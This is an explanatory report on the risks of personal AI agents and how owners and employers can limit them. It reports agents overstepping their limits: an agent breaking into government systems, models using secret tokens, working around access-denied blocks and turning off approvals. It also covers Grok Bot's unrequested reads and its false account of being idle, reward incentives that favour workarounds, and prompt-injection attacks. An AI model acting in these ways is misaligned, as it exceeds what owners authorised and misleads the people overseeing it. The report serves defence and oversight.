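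Incidents like these can't be used to estimate the share of tasks in which an agent oversteps, because news reports leave out the tasks that went well. Five incidents would be a rate of 0.5% if the testers had given Hatch 1,000 tasks, and 0.0005% if they had given it a million. The list is also incomplete, since testers can report only what they notice. They would discover a changed password at the next login, but they might never notice that an agent had opened a few folders it didn't need. The incidents are still useful as a list of things to guard against.

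### Why persistence can work against scope

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most overreach in coding work happens because the model is too eager to finish the task and treats actions as allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them.

Training can encourage an agent to exceed its instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. Developers want an agent that keeps trying when a page fails to load, so they reward finished tasks. But if the score depends only on finishing, an agent that bypasses an access restriction to complete a task scores higher than one that stops to ask for permission.

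Developers can subtract points for unauthorised steps, and OpenAI does penalise them in training. How well this works depends on how often the grader notices. In a simplified model, finishing earns 1 point and stopping earns 0. The grader notices a workaround with probability q and then subtracts P points. The expected score for working around the restriction is:

1 − qP

The workaround earns more reward on average than stopping whenever qP is less than 1, where q is the chance that the grader notices the workaround and P is the penalty, measured in finished tasks. If the grader notices one workaround in five, the penalty has to exceed the reward for five finished tasks before stopping becomes the better choice. But graders will sometimes mistake honest perseverance for a workaround, and with a penalty that large, the model may learn to give up at ordinary obstacles.

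A timeout and an "access denied" message look similar to an agent because both mean that a step failed. The agent should usually try again after a timeout, but when access is denied it should usually ask the owner.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She also cited how the model tells users what work it has done. According to Digital Trends' summary of an interview Jain gave to the Wall Street Journal, the model could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

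The same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The two problems she described also make each other worse, because an owner who gets an unreliable account of the work is unlikely to notice an unapproved step.

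GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence that a model can become more persistent while getting worse at staying in scope. It doesn't prove that one change caused the other, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate what had gone wrong. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than its predecessor and better at staying in scope. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. An owner therefore can't assume that an automatic update to a newer model will make the agent more careful.

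The danger seems greatest when a task can't be done as asked. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending ran into blocks, then broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed three other government systems. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had set up some of those tasks wrongly, so the agent couldn't reach the goal in the expected way.

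Stating a limit plainly helps a good deal. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A hacking challenge is very different from an errand for a personal agent, but an owner can easily add "if you can't log in, stop and tell me" to the instructions.

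Asking for permission is a weaker safeguard if the agent doesn't wait for the answer. In the same challenges, Astra often tried to ask the user before certain actions but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions. In the test most relevant to a personal agent, both models worked in realistic office software, including email, messaging, a web browser and sales tools.

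OpenAI deliberately made these tasks hard by using ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions, and a workplace with files or records that were easy to confuse. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default.

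| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate for unauthorised transactions is higher than the overall rate, so each category's rate is evidently based only on the tasks that tested for that category.

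Astra did better in every row. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions to about a fifth but made only a small difference to Astra. An owner who uses the raw model in a self-hosted agent doesn't get the policy unless they write something similar, and with an older model this could matter more than any other line in the set-up. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in more than 4% of the relevant tasks. Because the tasks were traps, this rate doesn't apply to ordinary shopping, but it is too high to let an agent use a bank card without safeguards.

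A second test started just after the agent had been blocked, for example by an access-denied error. With both models at their longest reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and even Astra, which OpenAI calls its best aligned model, did so in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the answers. The stakes were mostly low, and the test ran without outside controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

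OpenAI also tried to estimate behaviour on ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both models produce that step again while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then graded the results by severity. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at that level or above (0.135%) and Astra 34 times (0.063%, or roughly one in 1,600 tasks).

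In one flagged case, Astra was asked to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it was asked to set up an hourly helper for some programming chores, and it enabled every available action on the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. Those settings would have given the helper many chances to overreach too. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, against the general trend.

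This simulation comes closest to giving a rate per task, but it covers the work of engineers at an AI company, which is quite different from handling a person's travel and bills. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges has become less revealing in Astra. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When every task in which either model expressed this suspicion was excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. The direction of the result seems reliable, but its exact size should carry less weight because OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

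### When one task follows another

An always-on agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots, may work through many tasks without starting afresh. A permission that made sense for a task on Monday can then carry over to a different task on Thursday.

OpenAI tested whether an agent stayed within its limits over chains of related tasks in one persistent environment. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without notice, and it had to infer the new limits from records, earlier decisions and common sense. A monitor flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of chains with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of chains with ten. The violations included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document. OpenAI saw no severe breaches.

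If each task had the same independent chance of a violation, the 8.6% rate for chains of seven tasks would imply about 14% for chains of twelve. The measured rate is higher, perhaps because leftovers from earlier tasks make later ones riskier, or perhaps because of random variation. Letting the model reason for longer improved results in the longer chains.

The agent did much better when someone told it about a change. In a separate test that changed the scope or permissions partway through a task, Dots adapted correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. So it's worth telling the agent explicitly when a permission has ended, and starting a new session for unrelated work where the product allows it.

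Dots also look for work on their own. OpenAI fed them misleading notifications that encouraged inappropriate actions and saw no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. That is reassuring, but it tests how an agent behaves once it has started to act unasked, not whether the owner wanted it to start.

### Grok Bot's 31 requests

*xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (NewCore, 2026) describes the best-documented case of an agent acting unasked. The agent, Grok Bot, comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. NewCore has a commercial interest in the story because it sells the gateway, placed between agents and work apps, that caught the bot's requests.

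NewCore had given employees Grok Bot accounts connected to its work tools. When a bot tried to use a tool, the gateway could hold the request and send a notification to the employee's phone. A held request went through only if the employee approved it within three minutes.

The first employee asked the bot about the day's calendar. Hours later, at 18:50 and 19:40, the bot tried to open the calendar without a new request, according to the timeline in BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*. It tried three more times the next day. The notifications prompted NewCore's researchers to set up a second bot on a colleague's account to see whether it would do the same.

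The second bot offered a daily summary, and the employee declined and closed the laptop. That evening the bot tried twice to read a calendar in Notion, a note-taking and planning app. On the fourth day the employee gave it real work, approving each read for one call only. That afternoon the bot offered recurring help four times. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* lists the offers as a morning briefing, an evening count of code changes, repeats of other analyses, and accepting meeting invitations. The employee turned down all four. According to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, the bot replied, "I won’t set that up, and I’ll stop offering recurring check-ins."

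The last conversation ended at 16:14. At 7:46 the next morning, the bot tried to read Google Calendar, and within minutes it also tried Gmail, GitHub and Notion. A second burst of requests began at 11:13. The bot made 12 requests that morning, and the two bots made 31 over the five days. The gateway held all 31, and none reached the data.

Some reports describe a more direct violation of instructions than this. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, which summarises Ars Technica, reports that the employee discovered the background checks and then ordered the bot four times not to act independently. In NewCore's version, the employee declined four offers before the burst of requests. The bot's promise, read literally, was only to stop making offers, but most people would take that exchange to mean it would leave their accounts alone until they came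 back, and the product should have respected that.

The gateway's refusals could have produced some of the 31 requests, because a bot that gets no answer from the calendar may well try the mailbox next. NewCore's count therefore doesn't show how many reads there would have been on an account without a gateway.

### Why the bot denied it

The requests came from what xAI calls proactive check-ins, in which the bot looks through connected apps for something useful to do. xAI's servers start the check-ins at intervals, so closing the laptop didn't stop them. SocialMag reports that, according to xAI's documentation, muting the bot's notifications doesn't stop them either.

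At 17:38 on the day of the two bursts, the employee asked the bot what it had been doing. It looked through its history and answered that it had been idle overnight, hadn't touched any of the five apps and hadn't had a request blocked. All of that was wrong. The background turns don't appear in the chat history, and NewCore thinks the model probably had no record of them, which would explain the wrong answer without assuming that the bot lied.

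The two failures need different remedies. OpenAI can try to train GPT-6.1 Astra's successor to report its work more accurately. Training Grok Bot to be more honest wouldn't have given it the missing records, although a better-designed bot would warn that there are turns it can't see. In both cases, the owner can check the agent's answer only against a log that the agent doesn't write.

### The off switch

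NewCore reported its findings to xAI on 4 November 2026, and support staff confirmed the next day that the check-ins were a built-in feature. At that point neither users nor administrators could turn them off. On 12 November xAI added a "Proactive Messages" setting that can disable the check-ins, but left them on by default. A team's administrator controls the setting, so an employee who wants the check-ins to stop may have to ask the administrator.

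xAI's confirmation makes the central finding credible despite NewCore's interest in selling gateways. It also changes what the case is an example of. NewCore calls the behaviour misalignment, but the servers were running a feature that xAI had designed, on every account. xAI advertises that its bots become more proactive over time and pick up work before the owner has to ask. Some owners will want exactly that. The weak point was consent, because according to NewCore's lead researcher the documentation didn't explain that a check-in could open connected apps. Muse's reminder about a Signal message raised much the same problem.

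Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, which summarizes a Dark Reading report, notes that all 31 requests were attempts to read, although the connected apps also allowed the bot to send mail, change events and post to Slack. According to xAI's *Message and collaborate*, Grok Bot by default drafts messages and waits for approval before sending them. Reading had no such safeguard. Yet each unrequested look at a mailbox creates another opportunity for a stranger's email to redirect the agent while the owner isn't watching, and may leave copies of private text in the provider's records.

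Owners who don't need an agent to find its own work should turn this kind of feature off. If it can't be turned off, disconnecting the apps between tasks has the same effect, but it's tedious enough that few people will keep doing it.

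## How a personal agent reaches an employer's systems

An agent that someone installed to book holidays can gain access to their employer's contracts, customer records or source code. NewCore deliberately connected Grok Bot to its work tools and monitored it through a gateway. An employee can also connect an agent on their own, sometimes without noticing, and the employer may not find out until something goes wrong.

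### Six routes into work systems

What an employer can see and block depends on the services it uses and how it has set them up. The table describes what common business products allow.

| Route | What the agent can use | What the employer can see | What the employer can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work mail on a personal phone | Mail on the screen and in notifications | Which phone collects the mail, but not which apps read it there | Work mail on phones that don't meet its rules |
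| Browser signed in to personal and work accounts | Every work site with an open session | Logins and actions under the employee's name | Logins from devices it doesn't manage |
| Synced folder | Copies of work files on the computer | Downloads and changes, but not what opens the copies | Syncing to devices it doesn't manage |
| Company network connection left open | Internal sites and servers | The device and its traffic | Unknown devices, and systems the employee doesn't need |
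| Code repository key | Code the employee can read or change | Downloads and changes under the employee's name | Keys it hasn't approved, and changes nobody else has reviewed |
| Connector the employee authorised alone | Whatever the employee granted | The app, its permissions and who authorised it | Every app that an administrator hasn't approved |

Muse accessed Signal messages through Android notifications, and an agent could read the preview of a work email the same way. Many employers require a separate work area on the phone, which Android calls a work profile, and can stop personal apps from reading its notifications. If the employee has added the work mailbox to their usual mail app instead, the employer has much less control.

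An agent working in a browser has no particular reason to treat a work tab differently from a personal one. The employer's log might show that 300 customer records were opened from an employee's account on a Sunday evening, but it couldn't show whether the employee or the agent opened them.

A synced folder carries changes in both directions. If the owner asks an agent to clear out old files on a laptop, and one of the folders syncs with a shared drive, the files in that folder disappear for colleagues too. Most business services keep deleted files for a while, so the employer can usually restore them, although it can't undo the agent having read them.

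A connection to the company network, usually a virtual private network (VPN), lets a home computer use internal systems as if it were in the office. An agent that runs commands on that computer can use the connection while it's open. Code in a Cowork cloud session can't use it, but a browser that Claude operates on the owner's computer probably can.

A repository key is often just a file on a programmer's computer, and any agent that can run commands there can use it.

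A connector is the easiest route for an employee to open. It takes a couple of clicks and keeps working when the laptop is closed. It's also the easiest route for the employer to see and block, if someone has changed the settings. Giving the agent its own accounts and machine would close most of the other routes.

### The Vercel breach

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other businesses, disclosed in April 2026 that an attacker had got into some of its internal systems. The attack began with an AI tool that an employee had tried.

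The tool came from Context.ai, which in June 2025 released a workspace where AI agents could build documents and act in a user's other apps. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but its Google settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably took access tokens belonging to some of the tool's users.

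According to Vercel's statement (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google work account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. These often include API keys and database passwords. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back, and the attacker got only variables without that mark.

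Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later a few more accounts. It told them to replace the exposed keys and warned that deleting a project wasn't enough, because a stolen key would still work elsewhere. It closed the incident on 16 October. Trend Micro lists an alleged sale of Vercel's data on a criminal forum as unverified.

On a map of reach, the token led to the Google account, then to the Vercel account, the internal systems and finally other companies' keys. The employee had approved only the first connection. None of this required an agent to misbehave or follow an injected prompt, so using a model that passed every test described earlier would not have prevented it.

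Context.ai and Vercel agree that the breach started at Context.ai and passed through a Vercel employee's Google account, but they emphasise different things. Context.ai has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, while Vercel's statement leaves out how much access the employee had granted.

Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March, informed one customer and shut the servers down. It did not learn until April, through information from Vercel and further investigation, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. An employer that relied on the tool's maker for a warning would have waited about a month, and would also have needed to know that a member of staff used the tool.

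### Why access isn't permission

A work system accepts any request with a valid credential, so in practice an employee can lend an agent all the access they have. The employer gave them that access to do a job, usually under a contract or policy that limits who else may see the information. An employee who is allowed to read a client's file isn't necessarily allowed to send it to an AI company.

Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including the data it accesses. That may settle responsibility between the user and Anthropic, but it doesn't mean the employer has consented. The employer is also still accountable to its customers, who never agreed to the employee's choice of agent.

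Using a personal agent can breach confidentiality even if the agent works perfectly. When a cloud agent summarises a contract, the text goes to the provider's servers. If the employer has promised the client not to share the contract with outsiders, sending it there may break that promise even if nobody at the provider reads it.

An employer has further legal duties if the agent can reach customer data. Under EU and UK data protection law, an employer that has an outside company process personal data on its behalf needs a contract with that company, and an employee's private subscription doesn't meet this requirement. If the agent's access counts as a data breach, the employer may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch data protection authority had already seen a rise in reports of breaches caused by workplace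 use of chatbots.

In health care and finance, employers often have to keep certain records and show who viewed or changed them. An agent that uses an employee's login makes that history unreliable, because every entry lists the employee, even when the agent acted. Anthropic doesn't let organisations use Remote Control if they have its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or an agreement that it will retain no data. That restriction wouldn't apply to a nurse who used a private subscription to work with the same patient records.

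An employee who wants a personal agent to handle work needs the employer's permission, even if no technical control blocks the agent.

### What official bodies advise

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned on 12 February 2026 of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. On 29 April, in a written answer to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026), the Dutch government repeated the advice to be very cautious with experimental agents and not to use them on systems that hold privacy-sensitive or confidential data.

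The advice applies to the whole system, not just the task. A laptop with a synced folder of client files holds confidential data, and OpenClaw can usually open that folder even if the owner only wants it to sort holiday photos.

National cyber security agencies have been somewhat less strict about agents in general. In May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out access to most work mailboxes. They also suggest looking for ways to eliminate a repetitive task before automating it.

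The guidance recommends that employers keep a register of approved agents, each with its own identity, and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. Agents should use only tools from an approved list. Employers should also define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and decide which actions need human approval instead of leaving that to the agent.

A register works well for agents the employer has installed, but an employee's personal agent may never show up as an agent. It uses the employee's own login, so the system attributes its actions to the employee. The guidance describes a similar problem with an invented purchasing agent. An attacker misuses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action was taken under a trusted identity.

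The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (28 May 2026) acknowledges productivity benefits as well as serious risks. It recommends minimal access, trusted skills, human approval and regular updates, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*. This is more permissive than the Dutch advice, but the difference matters less for an employee acting alone, who usually can't set up the stronger organisational controls that Singapore also asks for.

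In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice that organisations should first work out how much autonomy an agentic AI system needs and what could go wrong, and should not rely only on safeguards built into the model or agent (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). When an employee starts using a personal agent for work, those built-in safeguards are often the only ones it has.

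### Controls on the account, the device and the service

Employers can apply controls to the agent's account, the device or the work service it connects to. Each control covers different cases, so an administrator who blocks the agent in one place may wrongly assume it is blocked everywhere.

Remote Control in Claude Code, for example, stays off on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans until an Owner, the plan's administrator, turns it on. Enterprise plans can also restrict it to people with certain roles. If the organisation later withdraws permission, Claude Code disconnects running sessions, though they check the policy only about once an hour.

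That switch covers only the organisation's accounts, so an employee could still sign in on a work laptop with a private subscription. To prevent this, the employer can set disableRemoteControl on the laptop itself. Anthropic says the setting applies whichever account the employee uses. Neither control helps if the employee uses a private account on a private computer that contains work files.

A company firewall is a clumsy alternative. Remote Control makes only outgoing connections, so blocking incoming traffic doesn't stop it. It also uses the same Anthropic service as the rest of Claude Code, so blocking that service would stop approved work too. Some employers instead route Claude Code's model requests through their own gateway, which makes Remote Control unavailable, but an employee who can change the settings can bypass the gateway.

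Gateways between an agent and work apps, such as NewCore's, can check only the traffic that passes through them. If an employee authorises a connector directly with Google, its traffic bypasses the gateway.

Employers can close that gap by requiring an administrator to approve connectors. This probably would have prevented the grant in the Vercel case, because the work service itself blocks unapproved connections, whatever agent or device the employee uses. The administrator then has to review each request, and approving every one within seconds adds little protection. It helps to ask what the tool is for and refuse permissions it doesn't need for that purpose. For example, a scheduling agent rarely needs to read the whole mailbox.

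Rules for managed devices can limit which programs and browser extensions employees install. Employers also need to consider connected folders, because Anthropic warns that connecting a folder on a company computer makes the folder accessible from a cloud session. An employee may see this as a choice about their own desktop, while the employer would see it as letting files leave the company's systems.

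Activity exports let an employer review what an agent did. Anthropic's Compliance API retrieves records of Cowork sessions on the web and mobile. Team and Enterprise owners can also stream Cowork events to their security monitoring tools through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data. Neither method covers an agent on a private subscription. If an employee uses the company's Claude account to plan a divorce or a job search, the employer may be able to retrieve those sessions.

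When an employee leaves or loses a phone, an administrator can use "Sign out everywhere" to end all of that person's Claude sessions and remove their enrolled devices. This doesn't cancel connectors to other companies' agents, which the administrator has to revoke in Google Workspace or whichever service issued the tokens.

### Do bans push use out of sight?

A common objection to strict rules is that staff will use the tools anyway and stop talking about them. Unapproved use is widespread. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. The survey dates from October 2025, according to CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026). The security company WatchGuard found in 2026 that 64% of employees at small and medium-sized firms admitted to unauthorised use, according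 to CIR Magazine's *Shadow AI presents cyber security challenge*.

Both companies sell products that benefit from concern about the problem, and the figures cover AI tools in general. Drafting an email in a chatbot is a much smaller step than giving an agent standing access to a mailbox. The surveys also don't show that bans cause secrecy. Showing this would require comparing how much AI use goes unnoticed at similar employers with and without a ban.

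Some evidence suggests that personal agents are following the same path. *Technical Advisory*, from the security company Bitdefender, reports that OpenClaw has visibly spread from personal use into corporate networks. But a 2025 survey of AI in Dutch public bodies found no sign yet of frequent use of more autonomous assistants. The survey predates most of the products that made agents popular, so this may have changed quickly.

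The NCSC largely accepts the objection. In September 2026 it advised employers to reduce unapproved AI use instead of expecting to eliminate it, because they can't block every tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Its older guidance, *Shadow IT*, warns that punishing one person will make colleagues reluctant to admit what they do. Staff may also keep quiet because they worry about looking lazy or less capable, according to the Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use*.

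This is a good argument against relying on a written ban, but a weaker one against blocking connectors, because a block works even if employees ignore the policy. An employer can block unapproved connections to customer records and still let staff experiment with AI on harmless material. Staff can then discuss what they use without admitting they broke the policy.

However, blocking agents can also create risks. An employee who can't connect an agent to the work mailbox might forward the mail to a private address or type the work password into the agent's browser. The employer would then lose the list of the agent's permissions and the button to withdraw them. An approved agent that does most of what employees want makes these workarounds less tempting, as does a quick answer to requests for new agents.

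## Limiting what the agent can do

An owner can tell an agent not to delete anything, or can restrict its access so that it can't. The instruction is weaker because it works only while it remains in the model's context. Ying and colleagues describe a widely reported case, apparently Summer Yue's, in which OpenClaw went through so much mail that the software compressed the conversation and dropped the instruction not to delete any emails. A limit set in the computer or the account applies however long the conversation gets. It also holds when an attacker controls the agent, provided the agent can't change the limit.

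### Where the agent runs

OpenClaw normally has the same access to the disk as the person who started it. The simplest protection is therefore to run it where that person keeps nothing important.

| Where the agent runs | What this protects | What the agent can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| A separate computer | Files, apps and browser sessions on the main one | Accounts signed in on the separate one, synced folders, devices on the same network |
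| A separate user account on a shared computer | Other users' private files and browser sessions | Shared folders, the network, and everything if the account has administrator rights |
| A virtual machine | The real computer's files and apps | Folders shared with the virtual machine, the network, accounts signed in inside it |
| The provider's cloud | The owner's computer and home network | Connected accounts, and folders connected through a desktop app |

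A spare computer helps only if the owner keeps it separate from their accounts and other devices. Signing in with their usual Apple or Google account may copy their photos, messages and saved passwords to it. The agent may also be able to reach a shared drive or another computer over the home network, so it is better to connect the spare computer to a guest network.

A separate user account costs nothing, but it's probably the weakest of the four, since a flaw in the operating system could give the agent's code access to the whole machine. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly, and the owner can restore a saved state after a mistake. A container, such as a Docker container, uses fewer resources but shares the core of the host's operating system. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026) explains that OpenClaw can run either its whole gateway or single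 tools in containers. The owner has to turn this on, because commands run on the host by default.

Telling the agent to stay in one folder is no substitute for enforcing that limit. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tried to get OpenClaw to read files outside its working folder by having it climb up the folder tree, giving it a file's full address, or having it create a link inside the folder that pointed outside. Averaged over six models, the defences stopped only 17% of these attempts. The test software initially recorded such attempts without blocking them, so the figure is little evidence of how well containers or virtual machines, which the researchers recommend, would work. It does show that models often don't refuse to leave the folder.

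None of these arrangements protects a mailbox that the agent is allowed to use. To limit the harm there, the owner has to change what the agent's accounts contain.

### Giving the agent its own accounts

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions someone has authorised. If the agent uses the owner's mail login, the mail service can't distinguish it from the owner and gives it the same access. If the agent has its own account, it gets only what the owner sends to it or shares with it.

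The owner can create a separate mailbox for the agent and set their main mailbox to forward only certain messages, such as those from an airline or the children's school. Password-reset links and login codes then stay in the main mailbox, where the agent can't see them. This works only if the forwarding rule is narrow, since forwarding everything would include those links and codes. The owner should also never use the agent's address as the recovery address for another account.

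Replies come from the agent's address, so recipients can see that the owner may not have written them. Strangers who learn the address can write to it, but a filter that accepts only expected senders blocks most of their messages.

For purchases, a prepaid or virtual card with a spending limit caps the loss. If the limit is £100 a month, an owner who doesn't check the card for three months could still lose £300. The limit also doesn't cover other ways to pay, such as the store credit used when an Instinct user's agent ordered a bikini. To keep the agent from spending store credit, the owner would also need to give it its own shop account.

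Calendars are easier to limit, because most services let people share a single calendar and choose whether the other account can see only busy times, see the details or make changes. An agent that sees only busy times can find a free hour for a dentist appointment without seeing that the next hour is for a job interview.

All this takes some work to set up, and the agent will miss messages that the forwarding rule doesn't cover. It seems worth it for mail in particular, since the main mailbox gives access to many other accounts.

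### Narrower permissions

Permissions can limit an agent to certain apps, sites or folders. Anthropic suggests giving the agent a dedicated working folder and backing up anything important. If that folder holds only copies, the user can replace a wrongly deleted file by copying it again.

Lists of permitted sites often cover less than they appear to. In Cowork, the setting that limits which internet addresses the agent can contact doesn't apply to connectors, Claude's Chrome extension, or the tools that search the web and fetch pages. If an owner allows only two sites in that setting, the agent may still be able to open any page in the browser.

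Read-only access to an email account prevents the agent from sending or deleting messages, but the agent can still read password reset links. A service may not offer the exact permission the owner wants. For example, Google's permission for writing drafts in Gmail also allows sending them, so an owner who wants the agent to write drafts but not send them has to rely on the agent's own software to prevent sending.

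Permissions can also end with the task. If an agent needs the mailbox for one hour a week, withdrawing its access between tasks protects the mailbox from a stolen token and from unrequested check-ins like Grok Bot's for the other 167 hours. It doesn't protect against a hostile email, which may still be in the inbox when the agent regains access.

A few broad blocks that the owner understands may be safer than many detailed ones. OpenClaw has separate lists of what it permits for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complex rules about which list takes precedence. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that owners may misunderstand these lists or loosen them, and that an automatic audit can miss the problem because the settings are valid but don't match what the owner intended.

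### Per-app permission on Android and in Claude

Android's Computer Control is a framework for assistants that the phone's maker preinstalls. An assistant requests access to a set of up to six apps, and Android shows the owner a permission dialog, which the assistant's developer can't leave out. If the owner agrees, Android runs the apps one after another on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots, taps, swipes and types. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only one session can be active at a time, and the owner can take over, for instance to confirm a payment.

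This is much narrower than accessibility access, which covers nearly every app on the phone. But it applies only to preinstalled assistants, so it doesn't limit an agent that the owner downloads and gives accessibility access. It also doesn't limit what an assistant does inside an approved app. For example, an assistant allowed to use a supermarket's app to reorder groceries works with the owner's existing account, including any stored card.

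Claude can use apps on macOS and Windows, and it asks before using each one, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Some apps are blocked by default, including investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps. The owner can add others to a blocklist, and Claude's requests to use those apps are then denied automatically. There is no sandbox between Claude and the apps it may use.

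Per-app permissions also limit what Claude can see more effectively than they limit the actions it can trigger. A link that Claude clicks in a permitted mail app can open in Chrome without the owner's approval, though Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window. Opening the link is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed, because a link can confirm a change of address or accept an invitation as soon as the page loads, and Chrome may already be signed in.

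Anthropic advises owners not to give the computer use feature access to banking, healthcare or government apps. Blocking these apps is sensible, but an owner who banks in a browser would have to block the browser or sign out of the bank.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Permissions that look harmless one by one can be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to check combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

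- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three and can't be split into separate sessions, the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions, but condition C covers making any change as well as sending data out. An agent that reads email from strangers and can delete the owner's files therefore needs supervision even if it can't send anything.

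Meta applies it to an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam email with instructions to forward the owner's private mail. The designer could remove A by letting the bot read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. Removing B would mean running the bot without real private data, which works for a test but not for managing an inbox. To restrict C, the designer could let the bot send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most owners would probably choose to restrict C, because a bot that reads only trusted senders' mail would miss much of the mail they want help with.

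An agent can also change properties partway through a session. Suppose it compares hotels on the open web without access to private data, and its owner then wants it to check their calendar. It can do this safely if it first loses the ability to open web pages, send messages or change anything. It must not regain those abilities in the same session, because its context could still contain a hidden instruction from a hotel's page, along with the calendar data. Starting a new session clears the context, but not any memory that the two sessions share.

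Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses the worst results of prompt injection, not agent mistakes or excessive permissions. An agent that reads only its owner's files and then deletes the wrong ones still complies with the rule. The rule is also poorly suited to agents that work in the background, because nobody is there to approve their actions. Meta's Muse reads messages, uses private data and can make purchases, so under the rule it would need a reliable check on its actions.

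### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data

Meta's rule limits what a misled model can do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from reaching the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. It works like this:

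1. A privileged model sees only the owner's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the last email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
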